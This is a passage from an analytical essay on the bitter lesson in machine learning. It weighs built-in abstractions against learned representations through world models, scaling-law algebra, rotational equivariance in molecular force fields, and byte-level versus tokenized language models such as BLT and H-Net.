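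This difference matters because cheaper chips make it less important to save arithmetic but don't make real throws cheaper to film. In a simulator, cheaper chips also make throws cheaper to produce, because computation can generate as many as anyone wants, with the action recorded each time. So the list's saving in data is likely to matter for longer for a robot in a real bowling alley than for a character in a video game, although how long also depends on how fast the supply of data grows.

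Whether the engineers can remove the list later depends mostly on whether they keep the videos. They could then train a new model on pixels in five years' time, whereas saving only the lists would make the abstraction permanent, at least for that data. Sun describes Moonlake's own choice as movable. The company divides the work between symbolic methods, such as code and physics engines, and a learned image generator. It regularly reconsiders where the boundary should be, and has made several versions of its model with slightly different boundaries. Staff move the boundary, partly in response to customers, so it is a removable default for the company, but the system cannot revise it by learning.

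Finally, the model that needs less data may not be the better one when data is plentiful. The model that uses the list would probably predict far better with a hundred filmed throws, but the pixel model might overtake it with a hundred million, because the video shows the ball's finger holes going round and the list has no entry for spin. Spin determines how much the ball curves, which affects which pins fall.

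Manning also makes the stronger claim. He said that abstraction does more than save computation and time, and that he thinks "it is just the right representation". One of his reasons is that people fully process only the small part of a scene they are looking at and have a rough, semantic description of the rest. Another is that worlds which run in real time leave little time for processing. But both reasons depend on computation being scarce, and Sutton expects that scarcity to ease. A data centre may not have to ignore most of its visual input, as a brain may because its energy is limited.

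His third reason, that abstraction helps with planning and consistency over long periods, is more convincing. *PoE-World* (2025) notes that Diamond, a pixel-based world model, still showed players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of play. In an object list, a wall stays where it is until something moves it. But pixel models have become more consistent too. Ball and Spencer report in *Genie 3* that Google's system stays consistent for minutes of continuous interaction, a marked improvement over earlier models.

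### Objections

The word "today" is the weakest part of Sun's case. In 2005 a vision researcher could have correctly said that SIFT features were the right abstraction level "today", because deep networks didn't overtake them until years later. Early success like this is the first stage of Sutton's pattern, so the fact that an abstraction is right today doesn't show whether it will last or when to stop using it.

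A company may find it harder than a laboratory does to give up an abstraction. Sutton's essay blames researchers' attachment to their own approach, and a company also has customers and investors to satisfy. Moonlake released its first product to game developers from a waiting list of more than 10,000 people, according to Enterprise AI World's *Moonlake AI Launches Open Beta for Its World Modeling Agent*. Customers' requests can show where an abstraction falls short now, but they are a poor guide to what would work with a hundred times more computation. Neither Sun nor Manning named a test result that would persuade them to work at the level of pixels.

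A different objection is that a model can't recover a detail once its input has left it out. This follows from a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $X$ be the video, $Z$ the list computed from it, and $Y$ the set of pins that fall. Then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The list can never reveal more about the outcome than the video does. It reveals as much only if everything it leaves out was irrelevant or redundant, and no amount of computation can close a gap.

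The loss can matter in practice. *MoWM* (2025) reports that world models that predict latent states overlook fine details that robots need to handle objects precisely. Combining them with features from a pixel-based world model gave the best results so far on a standard set of robot tasks. These latent states were learned, so learned abstractions can also discard too much. But they are easier to repair, because retraining with a different objective can change what an encoder keeps, whereas a person has to notice that the bowling list lacks spin and add it.

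Manning, Sun and Goodfellow answered this objection in the March article. They bet that a "disproportionately large share of economically valuable tasks" doesn't need high-resolution detail. This is a good bet for video games, because the designers decide whether a ball can spin. If it can't, the abstraction loses nothing by leaving out spin and is as exact as the rules of Go. The bet is much riskier for robots in the physical world, because no designer decided what can affect the result there.

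The podcast's host, swyx, raised the most difficult objection. He was thinking of JEPA (joint embedding predictive architecture), a family of methods, including Maes and colleagues' system, that predict learned latent states. If some latent representation suits the task better, he asked, "why not let machines do it for us instead of predefining it at all?"

Most of Manning's answer didn't address why people should choose the units. He agreed that a system needs a joint representation that gives it a consistent model of the world, but he disputed the claim by Yann LeCun, JEPA's best-known advocate, that models which produce one token at a time can never have one. Manning said the weights inside the transformer can still form a joint model of the world even though the output comes in sequence. That may well be true, but if anything it supports swyx's position, because the network learned the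 representation Manning relies on.

Sun gave a better answer in reply to a different question. He said a physics engine is only a tool, which Moonlake's model might use for bowling but leave out when training drones, where other aspects of the world matter more. On this account, people provide the abstractions and the model chooses among them. He also said the company is working towards a shared latent representation for sound, images and other media, so Moonlake is already leaving some of the choice to learning.

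The other possible answer is that finding a good representation takes data that may not exist. *OPINE-World* makes this point about learning during play, where an agent can't collect enough experience to train a latent world model from scratch. This is a good reason to supply objects to an agent that has to learn a new game in one sitting, but a much weaker one when a company has years of video to train on.

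### Adding structure now and removing it later

Hyung Won Chung, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a middle position two years before the Moonlake interview, in a guest lecture on the history of the transformer on April 11, 2024 (Stanford, 2024). He called the bitter lesson perhaps the most important piece of writing in AI, but rejected the conclusion that researchers should always use as little structure as possible (*Stanford CS25*).

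He began with the price of computation. By his reading of a chart from Sutton, the amount of computation a given sum buys grows tenfold every five years, somewhat faster than the recent growth Epoch AI reported. He then sketched how three methods perform as computation increases. The method with the most structure does best at first and then levels off. The second has less structure and starts badly, but later overtakes the first. The third has the least structure and needs far more computation before it works at all. A researcher whose budget falls in the middle of the sketched range should pick the second method, because the third would be useless for years.

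Chung argued that there is a best amount of structure to add for any given level of computation, data, algorithms and architecture. But researchers add structure only because they are short of computation, he said, so they have to remove it when they have more. He thinks they seldom do, because they can publish a clever addition but get very little credit for removing one.

His three curves were illustrations rather than measured data, but he also went through a real case in detail. The original transformer of 2017 had two parts with separate weights, an encoder that read the input and a decoder that wrote the output. Many later language models have only a decoder, which treats the input and output as one sequence. The two-part design assumes that inputs and outputs are different enough to need separate weights. That was reasonable for translating English into German, but in a chat the model's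 reply becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the assumption no longer makes much sense.

The structure could still help where its assumption held. At Google, Chung and his colleagues gave both kinds of model extra training on 1,832 academic tasks. They spent nearly all their time on the decoder-only models and about three days on the encoder-decoder ones, yet the encoder-decoder models improved much more. Chung guesses that academic tasks tend to have long inputs and short answers, because short answers are easy to grade, and that this suits a design with separate weights. A benchmark can therefore favour an abstraction simply because both reflect the same assumption.

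An encoder also lets each word draw on the words after it as well as those before it. Chung recalled that in 2018 this was worth perhaps 20 points on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a text, but that it made little difference in his later work with larger models. In a chat, it wastes computation because each new message changes how the encoder processes all the earlier ones, so the system can't reuse its previous results.

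Chung described this evidence as highly anecdotal, and it concerns a network's architecture, not its inputs. It does give a realistic idea of what removal involves: people had to build and train new models without an encoder, because training didn't remove it from an existing one.

By Chung's standard, the bowling list is acceptable if somebody intends to drop it. Sun's movable boundary is compatible with this standard, but Manning's claim that abstraction is simply the right representation conflicts with it, because if he is right there is no reason to remove the abstraction. Chung's rule is also harder to apply when data, rather than compute, is scarce. A robotics team that uses the list because it has filmed only a few hundred throws has no reason to switch to pixels just because chips get cheaper.

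Even when a team lacks only computation, it is hard to know when to switch from the list to the pixels. Chung warned that what is better in the long term "almost necessarily looks worse now". If so, a team that compares the two at its present budget will keep choosing the list until the curves cross. To predict the crossing, it has to train both models at several budgets and compare how fast each one improves.

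## How a built-in abstraction changes a scaling curve

Training two models at several budgets gives a team only a handful of points, and it needs a formula to extend them. A scaling law for data has the same form as the one for computation:

$$L(D) = E + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

Here $D$ is the number of training examples, $E$ is again the floor, and the coefficient $B$ and exponent $\beta$ set the curve's starting height and steepness. A built-in abstraction can change $E$, $B$ or $\beta$, and only some of these changes fit Sutton's pattern.

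### Coefficient, exponent and floor

If an abstraction lowers the coefficient and changes nothing else, it saves a constant proportion of the data. To match it, a general model needs

$$\left(\frac{B_{\text{general}}}{B_{\text{abstract}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

times as many examples, whether the abstraction has had a thousand or a billion. With an exponent of 0.5, a coefficient ten times lower cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

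An abstraction that raises the scaling exponent saves more data as the target loss falls. Suppose the excess loss, meaning the loss above the unavoidable minimum, is $100\,D^{-0.5}$ for a general model and $100\,D^{-0.6}$ for one with an abstraction, where $D$ is the number of training examples. To reach 0.1, the general model needs 1 million examples and the other needs 100,000, a tenfold saving. To reach 0.01, they need 100 million and about 4.6 million, a nearly 22-fold saving. If an abstraction lowers the exponent, any early advantage shrinks and eventually becomes a disadvantage. A model with an excess loss of $10\,D^{-0.4}$ starts far ahead of the general one but falls behind after 10 billion examples.

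A higher floor limits how good the model can get. The bowling list would have a higher floor because it has no entry for spin. Sutton describes an early lead that turns into a later deficit, and only a higher floor or a lower exponent can cause that.

If the general model's excess loss is still $100\,D^{-0.5}$, and the model with the built-in abstraction has a lower coefficient but a floor, with excess loss $0.05 + 10\,D^{-0.5}$, the curves meet where $90\,D^{-0.5} = 0.05$. This gives $\sqrt{D} = 1{,}800$, so $D$ is about 3.2 million.

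| Training examples | General model | Abstraction with floor | Abstraction without floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| 1 million | 0.100 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| 3.24 million | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.006 |
| 100 million | 0.010 | 0.051 | 0.001 |

Without the 0.05 term, the curves never cross, and the general model always needs 100 times as much data to match the abstraction. With the term, this ratio falls long before the curves cross. It is 44 when the abstraction has 10,000 examples and only 2.8 when it has 1 million. A falling ratio is therefore an early sign that the curves will cross.

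Statistics gives some idea of when to expect a floor. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) divides a model's error into several parts, including estimation error and approximation error. Estimation error comes from having too few examples, and it shrinks as data grows. Approximation error comes from a model's inability to represent the right answer, and more data does not reduce it. An abstraction reduces estimation error by leaving fewer candidate solutions, and it adds approximation error only if it excludes the right one.

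### How long a 100,000-fold advantage would last

Manning bet that abstraction could save five orders of magnitude of data. Suppose first that the advantage were in computation instead. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for the leading language models, a 100,000-fold increase takes

$$\frac{\ln 100{,}000}{\ln 5} \approx 7.2 \text{ years.}$$

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold growth, which puts the wait between 6.4 and 8.3 years. A laboratory with a fixed budget, relying only on chips that improve by 49% a year, would wait about 29 years.

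Growth may also slow. Part of it has come from the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach a sensible limit of about nine months around 2027. If they stop lengthening, fivefold growth drops to about 3.6-fold and the wait rises to nine years, unless companies make up the difference with more chips.

However, 7.2 years is how long the general method takes to match what the abstraction can do today. The people using the abstraction also get more computation in that time. If only the coefficient differs, they will stay 7.2 years ahead for as long as both curves hold. If the abstraction's curve has a floor or a worse exponent, the lead will end, but when depends on the shape of the curves as well as the size of the lead today.

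Manning's figure was for data, which makes the wait longer. A robotics team that doubled its filmed throws every year would need almost 17 years to multiply them by 100,000, however cheap chips became. Even if the videos already exist, processing them takes more than 100,000 times the computation, because a model usually has to grow with its data to use it well. If both grow 100,000-fold, the computation needed grows 10-billion-fold, which would take about 14 years to reach at the current rate.

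Simulated data is a partial exception, because it gets cheaper as chips do. The next example uses simulated data from quantum-mechanical calculations.

### Symmetry in models of molecules

Sutton's list of things not to build in includes symmetries. Researchers have also fitted scaling laws for tokenization, but nobody knows where the correct boundaries between tokens are. Physics does specify exactly how rotation affects a molecule. Its energy stays the same, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it.

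A force field is a model that predicts these energies and forces from the positions of the atoms. Chemists can calculate them with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method, but this is slow, so they train neural networks to approximate the results. A network that takes in only the distances and angles between atoms treats every rotated copy of a molecule as the same thing. That merges raw detail, so it is an abstraction in the sense used here. Just as convolution is equivariant to shifts, a network $f$ is equivariant to rotations if its output turns with its input:

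$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every input $x$ and every rotation $g$. An ordinary network has to learn this from examples.

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained four types of network on up to 34 million examples of molecules. Each network stores numbers for every atom and repeatedly updates them using those of neighbouring atoms. Only three of the types have built-in rotational symmetry, and those three differ in the kind of geometric information they use. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh widened each type until it filled the memory of one GPU, then fitted scaling laws. The halving figures below come from the fitted exponents and assume that data is the only limit.

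| Network | Geometric information | Data exponent | Extra data needed to halve the loss | Computation exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Relative positions, no built-in symmetry | 0.31 | 9.4 times | 0.142 |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.39 | 5.9 times | 0.173 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 4.0 times | 0.255 |
| eSEN | Finer directional patterns | 0.75 | 2.5 times | 0.403 |

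Ten times more computation cuts the unconstrained network's loss by 28% and eSEN's by 60%. Because eSEN has the better exponent, its advantage grows with scale, which is the opposite of Sutton's pattern. Equivariant networks tend to use GPUs inefficiently, so Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also compared the networks by hours of training on identical hardware. The more elaborate networks still had the steeper curves. They conclude that researchers should not leave a model to discover basic symmetries by itself, especially at scale.

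It's less clear that symmetry raised the exponents. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations, yet their data exponents range from 0.39 to 0.75, so much of the gain probably comes from the richer geometric information. Rotational symmetry also removes only three of the 60 numbers needed to describe the positions of 20 atoms. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh call the change in the exponent dramatic and say explaining it will need new theory.

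The unconstrained network may also have been a weak baseline. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh first tried plain transformers, which a follower of Sutton would probably choose, but training became unstable as they scaled them up. The network they used instead performed worse when they added layers.

They also tried to teach the unconstrained network symmetry through training. In one test they trained it on 1% of the data for 100 passes. The network overfitted on the unaltered data, but with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training examples (here, random rotations), it recovered its usual computation exponent of about 0.14. The gap to eSEN still widened as computation grew. In another test they added a penalty for inconsistent predictions on five rotated copies of each molecule. The computation exponent stayed the same, but training took six times as much arithmetic.

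### Half the loss at every budget

Transformers gave a different answer in a study of falling and colliding objects. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, simulated scenes with three to ten rigid objects. The models received the objects' surfaces at two moments and had to predict them at the next. One was a fairly standard transformer. The other was a transformer with rotations, reflections and shifts in position built in. With budgets $C$ from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOPs, the fitted curves were

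$$L_{\text{standard}} = 1.03\,C^{-0.268} \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = 0.14\,C^{-0.236}$$

The 95% intervals for the two exponents overlap, so there is no good evidence that they differ. The equivariant model's loss was about half the standard model's at every budget, which is a difference in the curves' coefficients. On its own curve, the standard model would need about 13 times more computation to halve its loss, which is a bit more than a year and a half of growth in computation at the current rate.

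The saving may be smaller in practice. Brehmer and colleagues compared theoretical operation counts, but two models with the same count could differ up to tenfold in training time because the equivariant one used many small operations that ran inefficiently on the hardware.

A little algebra shows how the two studies can disagree about the exponent. Both fit a loss that depends on model size $N$ as well as data:

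$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\eta}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Computation is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. If a team divides its budget between the two as well as possible, the exponent for computation is

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta\,\beta}{\eta + \beta}$$

For the force fields, the more elaborate equivariant networks scaled better with both size and data. The size exponent rose from 0.28 for the unconstrained network to 0.82 for eSEN, and the data exponent from 0.31 to 0.75. For the colliding objects, building in symmetry raised the data exponent from 0.379 to 0.734 but lowered the size exponent from 0.909 to 0.348, and the two changes nearly cancelled out.

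Brehmer and colleagues suggest that their equivariant transformer does well when small because it can represent free fall with very few parameters. They suggest that collisions need much more computation and additional ordinary capacity, which the symmetry does little to provide.

They also varied the amount of data with the training budget fixed at $10^{18}$ FLOPs. The equivariant model did much better when data was scarce, but a standard transformer trained on randomly rotated, reflected and shifted copies of the scenes became just as data-efficient after thousands of passes over the data. Augmentation still relies on human knowledge of the symmetry, but that knowledge is only in the training examples, so a later team can drop augmentation without redesigning the network.

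Even the standard transformer had objects built in. Half of its attention heads, the parts that combine information from different places, could do so only within a single object. Its output moved each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved results in early tests. The experiment therefore compares two models with built-in objects, and doesn't test whether a network should have to discover objects itself.

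A symmetry that holds in the physics can fail in a model's inputs if they omit the direction of gravity. The physics of a scene stays the same under rotation only if the direction of gravity rotates too, so Brehmer and colleagues gave that direction to the models as an input. Without it, the equivariant model could not have predicted which way a resting object would fall, and scaling could not have reduced its loss below a certain level.

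### Models that left symmetry out

Some prominent scientific models do not have rotational symmetry built in. Brehmer and colleagues mention AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, and a model that generates the three-dimensional shapes a molecule can take. They report that the teams behind both models found no benefit from equivariant networks and used ordinary ones with data augmentation.

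More recent work on molecules gives some support to learning symmetry from data instead of building it in. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo et al., 2026) tested the Point-Edge Transformer (PET), which learns rotational symmetry from augmented data, by training it to predict several properties with complicated symmetries, such as how electrons are distributed around a molecule. PET matched or beat the published reference models and ran faster. Larger versions were more accurate and more nearly symmetric, and the remaining asymmetry had little effect on most of the quantities chemists measure.

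Abbott and colleagues also found a real floor in some equivariant networks. These networks describe an atom's surroundings as a sum of directional patterns, from coarse to fine. Combining fine patterns takes a lot of computation, so designers usually stop at the fourth order or below. In a gold crystal, each atom's neighbours are arranged so regularly that the coarse patterns cancel out, and the first pattern that carries any directional information is fourth-order. A network that stops at the third order therefore gets almost no information about the directions of an atom's neighbours.

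Abbott and colleagues tested MACE, an equivariant network, on a property of gold with components up to the sixth order. They fitted each version of MACE to one structure of 64 slightly displaced atoms and tested it on 99 others. MACE learned the components within its cutoff and predicted them well in new structures. It could fit some finer components by multiplying coarse patterns together, but its predictions of them in new structures were often no better than always predicting zero. It couldn't fit the finest components at all, even on the training structure.

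The floor came from a cutoff that people had added to save computation, not from symmetry itself. A version of MACE with all the patterns it needed did well even when it was as small as the smallest PET model. With more computation available, the cutoff would be easier to remove. The case fits Sutton's complaint that built-in knowledge complicates a method, though here the knowledge was correct and the cutoff caused the harm.

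Some plain transformers go further than PET and take only atomic coordinates as input. According to *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026), they have learned locality and approximate symmetry from data, and they follow scaling laws like those in language and vision. The roadmap argues that elaborate equivariant networks are valuable because they learn from less data, and that simpler networks could represent the same functions in the limit. This fits a better coefficient in the scaling law more naturally than a better exponent, but it doesn't rule out a better exponent. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's work can't settle the question because they had to abandon their own transformers, and Abbott and colleagues' work can't because they compared PET with finished models rather than over a range of budgets.

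For proteins, the evidence since AlphaFold 3 mostly concerns a different choice, whether to train on amino acid sequences alone. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers, reports that sequence-only models proved insufficient and that researchers then put structure back. SaProt, for example, has extra tokens for local three-dimensional shape, and S-PLM has a separate encoder for structure. Rezaee concludes that specialisation moves rather than disappears, much as Brooks said of human design. But these results don't show that AlphaFold 3 should have kept equivariance, because a shape token adds information about a particular protein, whereas equivariance constrains how the model treats every protein.

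Computer vision had a similar dispute over convolution a few years earlier. The Vision Transformer of 2020 cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and lets each patch use information from every other patch from the first layer. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, writes that it set a new record once researchers trained it on more than 300 million images. Sutton predicts this crossing, although people also chose the square patches.

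*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, the amount of data or the training recipe can affect how symmetric a vision network ends up more than its architecture does. It also found that networks designed to be symmetric still deviate slightly from symmetry, because their nonlinear steps distort fine detail.

### Physics, Go and language

Some physicists think that learning a symmetry can be practically impossible. Nielsen quotes Kyle Cranmer on lattice field theory, which simulates fundamental particles on a grid of points in space and time. Cranmer describes such problems as nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but solvable once researchers enforce the symmetries. He suspects that learning without enforcing them takes more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more, but gives no measurements.

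The suspicion is reasonable, because these theories allow a separate transformation at every point of the grid. Three numbers describe any rotation of a molecule, so randomly rotated copies cover the possibilities fairly well, but randomly transformed copies of a large grid would cover almost none of them. In the same exchange, Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak. That would explain why it fits vision better than particle physics.

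Hardware also affects which abstractions seem to scale. Rieck points out in *The Better Lesson?* that Yann LeCun described convolutional networks in 1989, but they beat established vision methods only in 2012, after GPUs had made them practical to train. A reviewer in the 1980s could have rejected them for not scaling. Rieck thinks the conflict between scale and domain knowledge is often a false dichotomy and hopes that geometry and topology will supply the next general architecture. Equivariant networks that run inefficiently on today's chips could benefit from a similar change in hardware. But convolution is an example chosen in hindsight, and plenty of other methods from the 1980s never got hardware that made them practical.

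The Go program KataGo, which David Wu introduced in 2019, shows a simple way to avoid a floor in the scaling curve. Like AlphaZero, it learned from self-play, but Wu also gave it some facts specific to Go, such as which stones were close to capture. KataGo still received the full board, so adding these facts removed no information. It needed about a fiftieth of the computation of comparable programs, although much of the reduction came from improvements that had nothing to do with Go.

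Language models may benefit from specialised biases too. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, trained more than 6,000 small models on seven datasets of ordinary text, code and mathematics. They replaced the standard activation functions, the simple curves a network applies to its internal numbers, with curves learned on a particular dataset. They then froze the learned curves, which took only 128 numbers to describe, and trained new models with them from scratch.

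Teney and colleagues found that the learned curves helped on all seven datasets when used on the data they were learned from. Curves learned from Wikipedia text transferred well to other English text, but curves learned from mathematics did worse than standard ones on language and code. In mathematics, tuned curves improved accuracy by 1.3 percentage points for a model that answered many types of question, and by 3.5 to 7.5 points for models that specialised in one type.

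These biases came from a search rather than from anyone's theory of English or algebra, so Sutton should have little objection to them. But the models were tiny for language models, with only 40 to 120 million parameters. On the mathematics questions, the gain was 0.8 points with 4 layers and 1.3 points with 12, so it didn't shrink over that small range. Teney and colleagues call it an open question whether larger models would keep the benefit.

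### How far to trust the fitted curves

All of these conclusions depend on fits to fairly short stretches of a curve, and over a hundredfold range of data, a curve with a floor looks much like one with a smaller exponent. In the worked example, a team that measured the abstraction at 1,000 and 100,000 examples would find losses of 0.366 and 0.082. If the team assumed there was no floor, it would fit an exponent of about 0.33 and predict that the general model overtakes at 240 million examples. The true crossing is at 3.2 million, so the prediction would be 74 times too high.

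Fitting the floor as well doesn't necessarily help. In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) studied force-field networks for materials (machine-learned interatomic potentials, or MLIPs) with 10,000 to 1.16 million training structures. They chose the structures in ten different ways and found that the fitted floor could collapse to nearly zero when it shouldn't. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fixed the floor at zero in their fits for computation, and found values close to zero when they fitted data and model size together. Neither is strong evidence that the floor is absent.

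The exponents also depend on the rest of the experiment, including its data and its test, and not just on the abstraction. In Keane and colleagues' tests, the method of choosing structures changed the exponent by a factor of 1.6 to 2 within a single type of network. For comparison, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a factor of 2.4 between the exponents of the unconstrained network and eSEN. MACE usually beat M3GNet, a simpler network based on distances and angles, but with two of the selection methods it did worse at 10,000 structures. Energy errors also fell faster than force errors, and the ranking of the selection methods could reverse on a different test set.

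Lavie and colleagues go further and warn that the power-law formula may itself be an artifact of overly constrained fits. Brehmer and colleagues found no formula that convincingly described how loss depended on dataset size. Their computation curves fitted well, but their largest run used only a millionth of the computation that went into the biggest language models of the time. Taken at face value, their two formulas imply that the equivariant transformer's lead slowly shrinks and that the standard one overtakes it at about $10^{27}$ FLOPs. That is 100 million times the computation of their largest run, and the exponents are uncertain enough that the curves may never cross.

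## Tokens against bytes: the most controlled test

Language models allow a cleaner comparison than molecules or colliding blocks. Researchers can train two models on the same text, one on bytes and one on tokens. Since tokenization is reversible, the tokens contain all the information in the bytes, unlike the bowling list, which leaves out spin. That leaves differences in how much computation each model needs and how easily it learns, which researchers have now measured by training well over a thousand models.

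### How byte pair encoding works

Most language models get their tokens from byte pair encoding, or BPE. The algorithm starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a collection of text, and merges it into a new token. It repeats the last two steps until the vocabulary reaches a size the designers chose.

Suppose the collection contains "not" six times, "shot" five times, "hot" four times and "shots" three times. The letters "o" and "t" are adjacent 18 times, more than any other pair, so the algorithm first merges them into the token "ot". The most common pair is now "h" and "ot", which occurs 12 times and becomes "hot". Then "s" and "hot", which occur together 8 times, become "shot". If the designers stop here, "shots" is split into two tokens, "shot" and "s", and "not" into "n" and "ot". The collection's 65 letters become 27 tokens, a compression rate of 2.4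 letters per token.

The tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and averages about 4.57 bytes per token on English text, as Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues report in *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026). Its merges fix every token boundary and the average token length before the language model's training begins. People often add their own rules. Ordinary BPE doesn't merge across spaces, and the tokenizers of Google's Gemma models split numbers into single digits, according to Dauncey and Wattenhofer in *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

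Splitting digits works around one problem with BPE, which is that a token's ID doesn't show the characters inside the token. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes this problem in Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The model's input doesn't show a word's spelling, the positions of its characters or the separate digits of a number, so the model has to spell the word out in its reasoning before it can work on the letters.

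BPE also treats languages unequally. Most Chinese characters take three bytes each, and Qwen3.8's tokens average 3.84 bytes on Chinese Wikipedia. As a result, 64% of the tokens are single characters and many words are split. The same sentences take 2.6 times as many bytes in Hindi as in English. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that popular multilingual tokenizers make English tokens longer than the length that gives the lowest loss, and Hindi and Vietnamese tokens shorter.

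### Why bytes are expensive

A passage of 8,192 bytes is about 1,790 tokens at Llama 3's rate of 4.57 bytes per token. A transformer with full attention compares each position with every earlier one, which makes about 33.6 million pairs for the bytes and 1.6 million for the tokens. The bytes therefore need 21 times as many comparisons. The rest of the arithmetic grows in proportion to the length, so the bytes need 4.57 times as much of it.

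At a fixed compute budget, a byte model therefore has to be smaller or train on less text. *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling* (Lee, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared two models, each trained with about $2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs on about the same amount of text. At that budget, the token model could have 717 million parameters but the byte model only 180 million. The token model averaged 46.2% on seven sets of reasoning questions, and the byte model averaged 41.7%.

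### Letting the network draw the boundaries

Several groups have tried to keep bytes as the input while reducing the computation this requires. A small encoder reads the bytes and groups them into chunks, a large main network processes one vector per chunk, and a small decoder turns the results into predictions of single bytes. Most of the parameters are in the main network, which works on a short sequence. The systems differ mainly in how they decide where a chunk begins.

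The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, starts a new chunk wherever the next byte is hard to predict. A small, separate language model estimates the probability $p_i$ of each possible next byte, and its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

After "You miss 100% of the sho", the next letter is almost certainly "t", so the entropy is near zero and the chunk continues. After the space that follows "shots", many letters are plausible, so the entropy jumps and a new chunk begins. The designers control the average chunk length by setting the threshold for a jump.

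People also chose the rule itself, and the small model that applies it doesn't learn from the main network's mistakes. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) describes a study in which BLT still matched token models at equal computation, with models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on up to 4 trillion bytes.

H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the network. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, cite the bitter lesson as a reason to expect that a model without a tokenizer will scale better. Their system works as follows:

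1. The encoder turns each byte into a vector that also reflects the bytes before it.
2. A router compares the vectors at neighbouring positions and calculates a boundary score, $p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \cos(q_t, k_{t-1})\right)$. Here $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned transformations of the current and previous vectors. The score is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
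3. Where the score is at least 0.5, a new chunk begins, and only the vector at that position goes to the main network.
4. The system copies the main network's output for each chunk to all the bytes in it, and the decoder predicts the next byte at every position.

The difficulty is that a boundary is either there or not. Nudging the network's weights usually moves no boundary at all, so training can't tell which way to nudge them. H-Net gets round this by blending each chunk's output $\hat z_j$ with the one before it, in proportion to the boundary score $P_j$ at the start of the chunk:

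$$\bar z_j = P_j\,\hat z_j + (1 - P_j)\,\bar z_{j-1}$$

The lower a boundary's confidence score, the more of its output comes from the previous chunk, up to half. This blending makes the score affect the prediction gradually, so training can adjust it. When Hwang and colleagues removed the blending, chunk lengths fluctuated severely throughout training and the loss got much worse.

An additional loss term pulls the network towards a target chunk length, which is six bytes in the simplest version. The pull is soft, and chunks came out at 4.7 to 4.8 bytes on English, close to the length of BPE tokens. People also chose the similarity rule, the type of layers and the number of levels. There can be several levels because the main network can itself be another H-Net that groups chunks into larger chunks. Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free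 Hierarchical Model*, criticise the fixed target because designers have to tune it by hand. Their alternative raises the target from 5 to 6.5 during training, but people still have to set the schedule's warm-up period, loss threshold and adjustment rate.

Dauncey and Wattenhofer used reinforcement learning instead, treating each boundary as an action. Their network gives every position a probability of being a boundary, then samples boundaries from those probabilities. The reward is how much better the full network predicts the following bytes than the encoder alone does. This comparison removes most of the effect of some passages being harder to predict. Rewards count for 1% less with each byte of distance from the choice. Training makes a choice more likely if its total reward is above the batch average at that position.

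A model with 147 million parameters learned in this way to put most boundaries at spaces, although nothing in its design favoured spaces. Its loss on ordinary text was 1.297 bits per byte, against 1.299 for the same network with BPE boundaries. A separate model with 90 million parameters, trained on Python code, learned to use little computation on a software licence that appears often in the training data.

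H-Net's boundary method did badly in the same test, scoring 1.386, slightly worse than evenly spaced boundaries. This result probably understates how well the method can work, because Dauncey and Wattenhofer built all the encoders from transformer layers. Hwang and colleagues had found that H-Net works far better with Mamba-2 layers, which summarise a sequence as they process it.

Dauncey and Wattenhofer called their code repository "bitter-lesson-tokenization", but they still had to set a target of one boundary for every five bytes. Without it, they write, the model would put a boundary after every byte. The prediction loss rewards better predictions and doesn't penalise computation, so it always favours the finest units. BLT, H-Net and this method all learn something about where the boundaries should go, but people still set the level of abstraction by deciding how many boundaries there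 are.

### What H-Net gained

Hwang and colleagues compared H-Net with a standard 1.3-billion-parameter transformer that reads tokens. For English, both models received the same text and used the same computation per byte. They also built a version of H-Net that starts a chunk at spaces and similar characters. The table gives the losses in bits per byte.

| Training text | Tokens (BPE) | Chunks at spaces | Two-level H-Net |
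|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.730 | 0.726 | 0.715 |
| Chinese | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.703 |
| Code | 0.338 | 0.316 | 0.316 |

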